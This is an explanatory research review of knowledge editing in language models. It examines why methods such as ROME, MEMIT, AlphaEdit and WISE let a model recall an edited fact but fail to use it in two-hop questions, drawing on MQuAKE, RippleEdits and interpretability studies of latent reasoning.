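# Circuit-aware knowledge editing: making language models reason with an edited fact

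## What does it mean for a language model to use an edited fact?

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. It is useful because facts go out of date, models get some of them wrong, and retraining is expensive. Existing methods work well by the simplest measure, which is whether the edited model gives the new answer when prompted for the fact. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what tends to go wrong when a model has to use an edited fact. After an edit changes the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, the model gives his new citizenship correctly, but it still completes "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is" with "Washington D.C."

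That sentence takes two facts to complete: the man's country of citizenship and that country's capital. Researchers call each fact a hop, and they call the country, which the prompt never names, the bridge entity. The model also has to combine the two facts inside the network, without writing out an intermediate step. This is called latent reasoning. Here, a model uses an edited fact when the new fact carries through to answers like this as well as the direct one. Circuit-aware editing, the approach of CaKE and several later methods, starts from the parts of the network that combine facts (the reasoning circuit) and tries to make them use the new fact.

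When a model fails to use an edit, its answer usually still changes, but not to the right one. When Yao and colleagues put the Mathews question to models edited by three other methods, they got "Moscow", "Birmingham" and "not known". Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, took one editing method and sorted 200 of its failures on each of three models, all on questions about the consequences of an edit. The models gave the old object in 20.5% to 27% of these failures. In the rest, they produced a different wrong answer, unrelated text or something like "unknown".

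### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, and at each position the network keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Hidden states pass through a stack of layers: 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open models on which much of the work on circuit-aware editing runs. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it:

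new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Layers above a given layer can read what it writes there, but layers below it cannot, so a component at layer 10 cannot use information that first appears at layer 25.

Attention heads and MLP layers write to the hidden state. Only attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so anything about Eddie Mathews that influences the end of the prompt must pass through them. An MLP layer (the feed-forward part of a layer) works on each position separately. It expands the hidden state with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and brings the result back to the original size with a second matrix, the down-projection. Many editing methods treat the down-projection as a memory that maps a key, roughly "this is Eddie Mathews", to a value that holds facts about him.

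After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In a two-hop prompt, the positions that matter most are the end of the phrase that describes the bridge ("the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of") and the end of the whole prompt. Broadly, the lower layers compute the bridge and the upper layers compute the answer.

### Ways of writing a new fact

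*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). An edit, written (s, r, o → o′), changes only the object. The Mathews edit is (Eddie Mathews, citizenship, United States → United Kingdom). The triple contains nothing about capitals or languages, so the model has to supply those itself.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits a fact by changing a single matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) summarizes the steps. ROME runs a prompt about the subject and records the key k, which is the input to the down-projection W of one MLP layer at the subject's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model produce the new object when inserted as the output of W. Finally, it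 adds a matrix Δ to W such that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. Since Δ has rank one, it changes the output in proportion to the input's component along one direction, which ROME chooses using statistics on the inputs W receives for other subjects. The user must choose the layer in advance. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for the older model GPT-J, and Yao and colleagues use layer 5 in both Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Meng and colleagues call the best layers "middle" and Yao and colleagues call them "early", but both mean layers well before the halfway point.

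MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published a year later, spreads the change over several neighbouring MLP layers and can write hundreds or thousands of facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) belongs to the same family, but it projects the change onto directions that the keys of other knowledge do not use (their null space), so that the altered matrix gives nearly the same output as before for everything except the edited subject. Shi (2026) ran 20,000 Wikipedia articles through the model to find those directions for a comparison in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*.

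WISE, by Wang and colleagues (2024), leaves the original weights unchanged. It keeps a second version of the output matrix from an MLP layer near the top of the network as a side memory, and writes edits only to that version. A gate measures how differently the two matrices respond to the current input. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the model uses the side memory; otherwise, it uses the original matrix.

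LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a general fine-tuning technique that people also use for editing. It freezes the model's weights and adds to each chosen matrix the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while its two thin matrices at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. Shi's plain version trains for 40 passes over the edit sentence and six paraphrases of it. It adds matrices to every layer, so nobody has to decide where the fact is stored. But the training optimizes only for a high probability of the new object's tokens right after a prompt that calls for them. CaKE also uses LoRA to make its edits, but it trains on different data.

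### Where the edit falls in the question

The Mathews question is a first-hop-edit question because the edit changes the first hop, which now leads from Mathews to the United Kingdom. The second hop is an unedited fact, that the capital of the United Kingdom is London. "London" doesn't appear in the edit, so the model can only reach it by looking up the new country's capital. Shi calls such questions two-hop-curse questions, after an earlier name for the failure.

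In a last-hop-edit question, the edited fact comes last. For example, Cohen and colleagues use an edit that gives the musician Prince a made-up sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. A question about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records first requires the old fact that Prince founded the label, then the edited fact about his sibling. The answer is Nicholas Carminowe, the name that the edit put in. A model that had only learned to output "Nicholas Carminowe" whenever a prompt mentions siblings would get this right without identifying the founder, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned with the edited fact or just repeated it.

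There is good reason to suspect that edited models repeat the object the edit wrote instead of reasoning with it. Shi found that in 25% to 56% of the errors that fine-tuned and CaKE models made on first-hop-edit questions, the model had output the bridge, which is the written object in those questions. After an edit that makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the fine-tuned model gives the official language of her country as "Latvia". Models edited with plain LoRA fine-tuning answer 81% to 89% of two-hop questions correctly when the answer is the written object, but about 30% when the written object is only the bridge. Editing doesn't explain all of that gap, because the unedited models combine two facts of their own only 51% to 55% of the time on the same chains. The 30% should therefore be compared with roughly half, not with 100%.

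Repetition helps some methods more than others. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit tie the new fact to the subject's representation, but a last-hop-edit question may not name that subject. For example, a prompt about the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain the name Prince. This can make the last-hop-edit question the harder of the two for these methods.

### How MQuAKE builds and scores its cases

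Most of this literature relies on the MQuAKE benchmark. Zhong and colleagues built it from Wikidata, a public database of facts in triple form. They picked 37 relations and the more prominent entities, and drew chains of two, three or four facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. They dropped every chain with a fact that GPT-J could not recall. ChatGPT then wrote three differently worded questions per chain, instructed not to mention the bridge entities. To make the edits, the team replaced one or more objects in the chain with others that fit the same relation, and kept the case only if the new chain reached an answer and that answer differed from the original.

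One example edits two facts, making James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* instead of Andrew Stanton and moving the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. When asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered, the model should now answer Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. Before the edits, the correct answer was Emeryville, where Stanton's employer, Pixar, is based.

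These invented edits make up MQuAKE-CF, where CF stands for counterfactual. MQuAKE-T uses real changes, which the team found by comparing Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most are changes in who holds an office, such as a new prime minister, and each case has exactly one edit.

| Dataset | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | Total | Edits per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF | 4,879 | 2,535 | 1,804 | 9,218 | 1 to 4 |
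| 3,000-case sample of CF, current version | 1,135 | 1,136 | 729 | 3,000 | 1 to 4 |
| MQuAKE-T | 1,421 | 445 | 2 | 1,868 | 1 |

Experiments usually use the 3,000-case sample, CF-3k. Zhong and colleagues corrected it in September 2024 because some of its edits contradicted each other, one of several errors found in the benchmark. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) still reports 1,000 cases of each length, so it probably uses the uncorrected sample. Yao and colleagues report results on both CF-3k and CF-3k-v2, which is most likely the corrected version.

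*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) divides a set of two-hop MQuAKE cases into 240 with the edit in the first hop and 359 with the edit in the second, where the edit supplies the answer. The total, 599, is exactly the number of two-hop cases with a single edit in the current CF-3k. The other 536 two-hop cases in CF-3k have edits in both hops, so an edit supplies their answers too. If the two sets of 599 are the same, an edit supplies the answer in 895 of CF-3k's 1,135 two-hop cases, or 79%. The proportion is nearly the same in Shi's own test set, at 241 of 300. A method could do very well on cases where an edit supplies the answer and still fail at what the Mathews example requires.

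Multi-hop accuracy is the share of cases that the edited model gets right. Each case words one question in three ways, and the model gets the case right if it answers any of them correctly. This is lenient, since a model with an independent 30% chance on each wording would score 66%. Answers to the three wordings are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the score is still a poor measure of whether the model answers consistently. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* therefore also reports accuracy per question. Shi, who follows CaKE's protocol, accepts a case if the model gets either a fill-in-the-blank version or a question version right. Multi-hop accuracy figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

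The definition of hop-wise accuracy is less settled. *PokeMQA* (2023) has the model write out its intermediate answers and counts a case as correct only if the entire chain matches the correct one. Yao and colleagues use the term for models that write out no intermediate answers, and describe it as correctness at each reasoning step. They also discuss the scores as accuracy on single-hop questions, so they most likely ask the model about each hop separately. Zhong and colleagues use two related measures. Edit-wise success is the share of edited facts that the model can recall, and instance-wise accuracy is the share of cases in which it can recall every fact in the chain.

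Comparing these measures showed that edited models could recall new facts but usually failed to use them to answer multi-hop questions. After ROME edited GPT-J, edit-wise success was 88.3% and instance-wise accuracy was 84.6%, so in most cases the model had all the facts it needed. But its multi-hop accuracy fell from 40.5% before the edit to 7.4%. With MEMIT, the model recalled 96.2% of the new facts, but its multi-hop accuracy was 7.0%. On the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T, the model edited with ROME recalled every edit but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop cases correctly.

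### RippleEdits, paraphrases and locality

Cohen and colleagues cover a wider range of consequences with their benchmark, RippleEdits. Its abstract gives the number of edits as 5,000, though the three groups it lists (recent facts, random facts, and facts about popular entities) add up to 4,000. The earlier edit to Prince's siblings can illustrate the benchmark's six tests. Compositionality I corresponds to first-hop-edit questions, such as one about the profession of Prince's sibling. Compositionality II corresponds to last-hop-edit questions, such as one about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. A third test covers logical implications, for instance that Carminowe's sibling must now be Prince, and a fourth covers other names for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson. The last two check that other facts are unchanged: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling, and his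 mother should still be the same person.

In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues also score a method only on edits that took hold, and only on questions whose underlying facts the model could produce beforehand, so a failure can't be explained by the model not knowing the second hop. MQuAKE checked for this prior knowledge only in GPT-J. Vicuna-7B, the other model in the original MQuAKE experiments, could recall all the facts of a chain in only 62.4% of cases before any edit. Under the stricter conditions of RippleEdits, the existing editing methods still averaged only between 38% and 66% across models. They always scored at least 86.8% on questions that used another name for the subject, but did much worse on most of the other tests.

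Two older tests usually accompany these benchmarks. One is the paraphrase test, which asks about the edited fact in different words, such as "Which country is Eddie Mathews a citizen of?" after an edit that used "Eddie Mathews is a citizen of". It checks that the model's new answer doesn't depend on the exact wording of the edit. The model can pass without combining the edited fact with a second one, so a method can do well on paraphrases and still fail nearly everything in MQuAKE.

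A locality test checks whether an edit changed the model's other answers. Meng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J inserted every new fact but left the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. Papers test locality differently. Shi takes facts the model had right before the edit, some with the same relation but a different subject and some unrelated, and counts how many the model still gets right. Yao and colleagues use general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. A model that treated every baseball player as British after an edit could pass those benchmarks but would fail Shi's test.

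## How does a model combine two facts without writing out the steps?

An unedited model can get from Eddie Mathews to Washington D.C. in two ways. It can look up his country and then that country's capital, or it can rely on a direct association between the man and the city. A change to his citizenship carries through to the answer only if the model takes the two-step route. Yao and colleagues write that route as

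answer = F2(F1(e1, r1), r2)

Here e1 is the subject, and r1 and r2 are the two relations. Given Eddie Mathews and citizenship, F1 returns the United States, which is the bridge. Given the United States and capital, F2 returns Washington D.C. Each further hop applies another function to the previous result.

In this account, the network computes the answer in three stages. Early layers work out the bridge at the last token of the first-hop phrase, "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of". In the middle layers, attention carries the bridge and the second relation to the last token of the prompt (MCircKE, a later editing method, maps the individual attention heads involved). Later layers look up the capital at that token. F1 and F2 are both fact look-ups, but different layers perform them, so F2 can't use a fact stored only in the early layers.

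### Finding the bridge inside the network

The bridge never appears in the text, so researchers look for it in the hidden states. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) scores how strongly a hidden state predicts the bridge's name. To check the score, the paper has the model continue after the first-hop phrase and a comma, where a name would naturally follow. In most middle and late layers, raising the score increased the probability of the bridge's name more often than chance would predict.

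Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced the later stages as well. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They ran the prompts on six models with 32 to 80 layers and compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

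Their main tool was Patchscopes, a form of patching. The researcher runs the question and saves the hidden state at one position and layer. A second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". The researcher replaces the hidden state of "x" with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the model writes about John Lennon, the saved state contained the bridge. Biran and colleagues tried every layer as the insertion point, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any continuation named the bridge. This test is lenient, although a model is unlikely to name John Lennon by accident.

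On correctly answered questions, the researchers found the bridge at the end of the first-hop phrase in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the answer at the last token in 71% to 86%. In all six models, the answer appeared at a later layer than the bridge. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. In the upper part of the network, MLP layers contributed more than attention to producing the final word.

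The stage in between is less clear. If the last token receives the bridge and then uses it to find the answer, the bridge should appear there first. But in three of the six models, the bridge first appears at the last token in a later layer, on average, than the answer does. In Llama 3 8B the averages are 14.3 for the bridge and 13.5 for the answer. This isn't a direct contradiction, because the bridge and the answer are not always both readable, so the two averages come from different sets of questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), however, compares the two within single questions on Llama 3 and finds many in which the final answer becomes readable before the first bridge. The share of such questions grows with the number of hops.

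These results weaken the case for a strict order but don't settle it, because a decoder can miss information that the network uses or find information that the network doesn't use. Experiments that change the computation are better evidence. Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the end of the first-hop phrase, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. With this test or one of two decoding methods, they detected information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

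### Swapping the bridge and the relation

Yao and colleagues tested the formula more directly by changing its inputs. In their example, the model has to name the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. At the last token, they replaced the representation of France with that of China and counted a success if the model now answered "Renminbi". In a separate test, they kept France but replaced "official currency" with "capital", so the answer should become "Paris".

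| What they swapped | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity | 85.35% | 97.29% |
| Second relation | 56.20% | 55.40% |

The entity result is strong evidence that the later layers can apply the second relation to whatever bridge entity is represented at the last token. Damaging the hidden state might also have changed the answer, but it would not have produced the new country's currency. The test can't show that the model normally reaches every correct answer this way.

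Relation swaps work only a little more than half the time, which fits the formula less well, since F2 needs both inputs. Some swaps may fail because the words "official currency" are still in the prompt, so later layers can recover the original relation through attention. They can't recover the original country this way because its name isn't in the prompt.

### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

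The title *Hopping Too Late* refers to one explanation for failures. If the model finds the bridge in too late a layer, the remaining layers may not store the fact needed for the second hop. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge does appear later in failures, at layer 11.9 on average compared with 8.9 in successes. The other five models show smaller differences, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appears slightly earlier in failures.

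Biran and colleagues tested this more directly with back-patching. They saved the hidden state from a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the early layers process the saved state without new training or adding the bridge to the prompt. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the models had failed. In the Llama models, it worked somewhat better at the last token than at the end of the first-hop phrase.

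Those percentages count a question as fixed if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical for answering questions because nobody knows the right pair in advance. Still, the result shows that many failed runs contain enough information for a correct answer. Whether the bridge comes too late depends on where the second hop reads it, which Shi later measured layer by layer.

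Yao and colleagues divided the failures further into two groups, using the same prompts. In both groups, the model answers the two single-hop questions correctly. They call a failure "inconsistent" if the model can answer the same second hop when the question reaches the same bridge from another subject. For example, it might fail to name the capital of Fyodor Dostoyevsky's country but succeed for another Russian. They call a failure "incorrect" if the model fails from every subject that leads to that bridge. The table gives the share of cases in which they found each item with Patchscopes, and in brackets the average layer at which it first appeared.

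| | Llama-3: correct | Llama-3: inconsistent | Llama-3: incorrect | Qwen2.5: correct | Qwen2.5: inconsistent | Qwen2.5: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, end of first-hop phrase | 63.1% (6.3) | 75.2% (6.0) | 48.7% (8.2) | 71.2% (4.3) | 74.1% (4.7) | 46.7% (5.1) |
| Bridge, last token | 67.8% (13.2) | 59.8% (9.8) | 17.7% (21.1) | 52.9% (7.9) | 63.7% (9.5) | 18.9% (13.5) |
| Second relation, last token | 66.9% (14.0) | 49.0% (13.8) | 28.1% (13.7) | 75.8% (8.1) | 75.2% (10.4) | 44.8% (9.7) |
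| Answer, last token | 56.5% (18.8) | 22.7% (20.7) | 18.3% (18.0) | 71.2% (16.4) | 39.4% (17.4) | 25.2% (11.4) |
| Number of questions | 1,005 | 1,032 | 1,240 | 241 | 252 | 275 |

They attribute the incorrect cases to a propagation failure, in which the bridge never reaches the last token. This fits the Llama-3 figures well. The bridge is readable at the end of the first-hop phrase in nearly half of the incorrect cases, but at the last token in fewer than a fifth, and then only around layer 21 of 32. Part of the problem starts earlier, because the bridge is also readable less often at the end of the first-hop phrase than it is in correct cases.

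For the inconsistent cases, they propose that the bridge arrives but its signal is too weak to trigger the second look-up. To test both explanations, they used back-patching and cross-position patching, which copies the hidden state from the end of the first-hop phrase into the last token. Both interventions repaired many failures, but back-patching did better on the inconsistent cases and cross-position patching usually did better on the incorrect ones. This difference is good evidence for separating the two groups, and for propagation failure in particular, because supplying the missing state directly helps.

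Back-patching is weaker evidence that the signal is faint, because it sends the state through more layers as well as strengthening the bridge. That is why Biran and colleagues could use it as evidence that the bridge arrives too late. A cleaner test would strengthen the bridge at the last token and change nothing else.

The Qwen2.5 figures also fit the weak-signal account poorly. A weak bridge should be harder to detect, yet Patchscopes finds it at the last token in 63.7% of inconsistent cases and only 52.9% of correct ones. With about 250 questions in each group, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The second relation is detected equally often in both groups. Patchscopes measures whether a state is readable rather than how strong it is, so the account could still be right, but the Qwen2.5 detection rates don't support it. Llama-3 fits the account better, because the bridge is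 found less often in inconsistent cases. But the second relation drops further, from 66.9% in correct cases to 49.0% in inconsistent ones, so a missing relation could explain some of those failures.

### When the bridge drowns out the answer

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) offer nearly the opposite explanation, that the bridge is too strong. They studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge is Maria and the answer is Leopold. Across 568 such chains of three people, they compared the scores Llama 2 7B gave to three candidates. The right answer scored highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge in 42.4%, and the result of applying the second relation directly to the subject (here, Mozart's own spouse) in 5.3%. Repeating the bridge, which Shi saw so often in edited models, is therefore also a common mistake in an unedited model.

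To see why, they traced which layers and positions raised the score of the final word. The position of the first relation, "mother", had more influence in the failures than in the successes. A model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "mother" is the same whether or not "spouse" follows. By the upper layers, that state already predicts "Maria" as the next word. The last token copies it around layer 28, which leaves only three or four layers to get from Maria to Leopold. Those layers raise the score for Leopold, but the copied state raises the score for Maria more.

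This would explain why a readable bridge doesn't guarantee a correct answer in Qwen2.5. But Yao and colleagues used prompts in the other order, such as "the capital of the country of…", where the second relation comes before the subject and can influence everything after it. Nobody has shown that the bridge's signal also overwhelms the answer's in that order.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues built back attention, a small component that lets an early layer read hidden states from higher layers. The model then runs again from that early layer. With back attention at layer 6, accuracy on the two-hop dataset of Biran and colleagues rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The starting figures are for the models before the team trained the component, so training on the task may account for some of the gain. On "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the component mainly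 brought back the state at "mother" from layers 27 to 30, as intended. Like back-patching, it helps by giving the model more layers in which to use a late bridge, so it fits both the idea that the bridge comes too late and the idea that it is too strong.

### Right answers without the second step

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge, which researchers call a shortcut. If "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear together often enough in its training text, the model can name the capital of the country where the tower stands without identifying the country. Shortcuts matter for editing because a direct association between Eddie Mathews and Washington D.C. could remain after an edit changes his citizenship in the model.

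Biran and colleagues tried to exclude questions that a model could answer through a shortcut. They left out parts of each prompt, and if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", they dropped the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the dataset. The filter can be too strict, because a model may infer the missing "the performer of" and then reason through both steps. It can also be too lenient, because a direct association may be too weak to produce the answer to a shortened prompt but strong enough to decide the answer to the full question.

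Yao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions that such a filter removes. They used AlphaEdit to change the first hop and checked whether the two-hop answer changed to match, which it did in about 65% of cases. A pure shortcut from subject to answer should have left the old answer in place, so the model must often have been using the bridge. The other 35% could be shortcuts, or edits that failed for some other reason.

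Some models probably use both routes. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studies tasks such as going from a book's title to its author's birth year, and finds that models sometimes compute the intermediate result and sometimes go directly to the answer. The route depends on how the model represents the words. The model tends to go directly when roughly the same shift in that representation space leads from every input to its final answer. If Qwen2.5 reached some of its correct answers directly, the bridge would be missing from those cases, which could explain why it is less common in correct answers than in inconsistent ones. The published figures can't confirm this, because they don't separate correct answers by route.

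The two routes can also compete. Yao and colleagues describe a prompt about which country the creator of *Hamlet* was a citizen of. Around layer 27, the model's leading candidate is "England", but it writes "Denmark", the country where the play is set.

### When training teaches a model to combine facts

Real training data is too large and varied to show why a model composes some facts and not others, so several teams train small models on made-up facts. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on first hops (a → b) and second hops (b → c) and then asked for c given a. The models failed, even though they had learned both facts. When the team took the hidden state that represented b as an answer and inserted it where b should be the subject of a question, the model couldn't produce c. Training had not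 required the model's representations of b as an output and b as an input to be at all similar.

The remedy was to add "identity bridge" examples, in which the model repeats the bridge (b → b). With one relation for each hop, accuracy on unseen two-hop questions rose to nearly 100% in models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations per subject increased from one to nine.

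A much simpler model shows why repetition helps. It has no sequence of steps, and just adds up one row of scores for each word in the question:

scores(a, r1, r2) = W[a] + W[r1] + W[r2]

Each row of W contains a score for every possible output. The row for r2 raises the scores of all the final answers together, so the row for a has to pick out the right one, c, although no training example links a to c. Training on b → b and b → c gives the row for b two peaks, one at b and one at c. Training on a → b puts a peak at b in the row for a. Gradient descent tends towards a W with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which favours rows that share patterns. The solution with the smallest norm makes the row for a resemble the row for b, so it gains a peak at c as well. Lin and colleagues prove that, with one relation per hop and enough entities, the right answer then always scores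 highest, and that without the repeated bridges it never does. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) reaches a similar result by another proof, again in a simplified setting.

This model answers two-hop questions without a second step because it has learned a direct link from a to c. Lin and colleagues argue that larger models do much the same. They fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed directly by "was born in the city of". When a model had answered the full question correctly, the right city had also become much more likely as a completion of the shortened prompt. But a model that inferred the missing relation and then combined the two facts would give the same result, so the test can't distinguish a direct link from real composition.

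Pretrained models can repeat words, so they start with something like the identity bridge. This may be why failures in small models don't always carry over to them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training a language model on an invented fact, such as "Kevin's favourite programming language is Python", and then asking who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model often answers correctly. Since the fact is invented, the model can't have learned a shortcut from Kevin to Python's creator. The result is encouraging for editing because the question has the same form as a first-hop-edit question, and the model combined a newly trained fact with an old one. The paper also warns that artificial experiments can produce failures that are poor evidence about large models.

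Ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee this skill, however. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about three people's birth years, even though both facts were in the prompt. The models didn't have to recall any stored facts, so their trouble was in following the link from one fact to the other.

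In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what a model needs to have practised. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts and 273,600 two-hop examples, with 2,000 of the facts appearing only on their own and never in a two-hop example. The model eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions when both facts had appeared in other two-hop examples. Later in training, it also improved on questions where one of the 2,000 facts came first, but it stayed near chance when one came second, however long the training went on.

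The model failed at the second hop, in its upper layers. The first hop worked, because once the model had trained for long enough, Zhang and colleagues could take the bridge's hidden state from one fact, insert it into a question that reached the same bridge through another fact, and still get the right answer. For a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output, a step that a linear map reproduces almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to use the bridge to look up something new, and they had never been trained to do that with the unpractised facts.

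They then had the model run the same four layers twice, so that the layers that had learned to look up single facts could also perform the second hop. When the second hop was unpractised, accuracy in the original test rose to 97% if the first hop was practised and to 84% if it was not. For a Llama-style model trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 74% and 62%.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a harder test, in which the bridge appears in no two-hop training example. An ordinary looped transformer answered almost no questions correctly. Two of their three looped designs, which pass the bridge to the second loop as if it were an input word, answered nearly all of them correctly when trained only on the answers. But when Zhang and Chen trained their models to predict every word, as language models are trained to do,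 accuracy rose and then fell, even though the models could still recall both facts. The failure was again in the second hop.

An edit usually teaches a fact without two-hop examples. If the findings of Zhang and colleagues carry over to edited models, the new fact should be easier to combine when it comes first and an old, practised fact comes second, as with Kevin and Python, than when it comes second itself, because the upper layers have never learned to retrieve it from a bridge entity. Plain LoRA models do far better on questions where the last hop was edited, which seems to contradict this, but they can answer those questions by repeating the new object.

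## Why do edits to a few layers miss this circuit, and does adding deeper layers help?

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and WISE change one layer or a few neighbouring ones, whereas plain LoRA fine-tuning can change every layer. Edits to so few layers can only work if the model retrieves the fact there, and which layers it retrieves a fact from depends on where the fact comes in the question.

Yao and colleagues describe all these methods with one formula for the output of an edited MLP layer:

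FFN(x) = Wx + G(x)·δ(x)

Here x is the input to the down-projection at one token position, Wx is the output before the edit, and δ(x) is the change the edit makes. The gate G(x) equals 1 when x represents the subject of the edit and 0 otherwise, so the edit changes the layer's output only for that subject.

In ROME, δ(x) is Δx, where Δ is the rank-one matrix added to W. Δx grows with how closely x resembles the subject's key, so the formula's on-or-off switch is a simplification. In WISE, δ(x) is (W′ − W)x, where W′ is the side memory, and a threshold gate switches this term on or off.

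The two kinds of edit take effect at different depths. Yao and colleagues edited a model to give Korean as the official language of Japan, then tracked the new answer's rank at the last token in each layer. With MEMIT, the rank climbed gradually through the middle and later layers, as in the unedited model but sooner. With WISE, it jumped to the top around layer 29. The early edit changes the information about Japan that later layers use, while the late edit replaces an answer the model has already produced.

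### Two ways to miss the fact

An edit to early layers should fail when its subject is only a bridge between the question and the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, change the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford and ask for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The word "Spain" isn't in the question, so the early layers have no token for Spain to process. The model infers Spain in layers after the edited ones, so the gate stays at 0 and the upper layers retrieve Madrid.

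The Patchscopes results fit this explanation in Llama-3, where ROME edits layer 5 and the bridge first becomes readable at layer 6.3 on average in correctly answered questions. They fit less well in Qwen2.5, where ROME also edits layer 5 but the bridge appears at layer 4.3, so Spain can often be read from the state that reaches the edited layer. The edit could still miss if its key, which was computed from a prompt that names Spain, differs too much from the representation of Spain inferred from Picasso.

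An edit to late layers should fail when another reasoning step depends on the fact. Suppose WISE changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship near the top of the network. By then, the model has already used the United States to retrieve its capital, Washington D.C. The edit can change the model's answer to a question about his citizenship, but not which country's capital the model retrieves.

### Accuracy by the position of the edited hop

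Three teams have grouped two-hop questions by which hop the edit changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. It includes PMET, a method similar to MEMIT that also edits early MLP layers.

| Method | Model | First hop edited | Second hop edited | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 16.7 | 7.8 | Yao and colleagues |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6 | 8.3 | Yao and colleagues |
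| WISE | Llama-3-8B | 49.9 | 67.4 | Yao and colleagues |
| WISE | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 33.6 | Yao and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 9 | Shi |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 30 | 6 | Shi |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen3-8B | 39 | 12 | Shi |
| PMET | GPT-J | 64.3 | 2.9 | Zhang and colleagues |

The test sets and scoring rules differ, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Shi's first-hop figures come from 59 cases for Qwen2.5 and 23 for each of the other models. On a larger set of 213 such questions, AlphaEdit scores between 46% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues used about 300 cases in each group and, unlike Shi, scored the two wordings of each question separately. The PMET row shows their results for the question format; in the fill-in-the-blank format, the figures are 43.4% and 4.6%. Yao and colleagues don't name their measure, but it is probably multi-hop accuracy.

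The difference goes in the predicted direction in every row. The evidence is strongest for edits to early layers, because the correct answer in the second-hop column is the edit's new object. Plain LoRA models usually answer these questions correctly, quite possibly by repeating that object. AlphaEdit and PMET rarely produce it, as one would expect if the edit never became active. AlphaEdit also fails when both hops are edited, with 2% to 10% correct. Those questions include the subject of the first edit, but the subject of the second is again a bridge entity.

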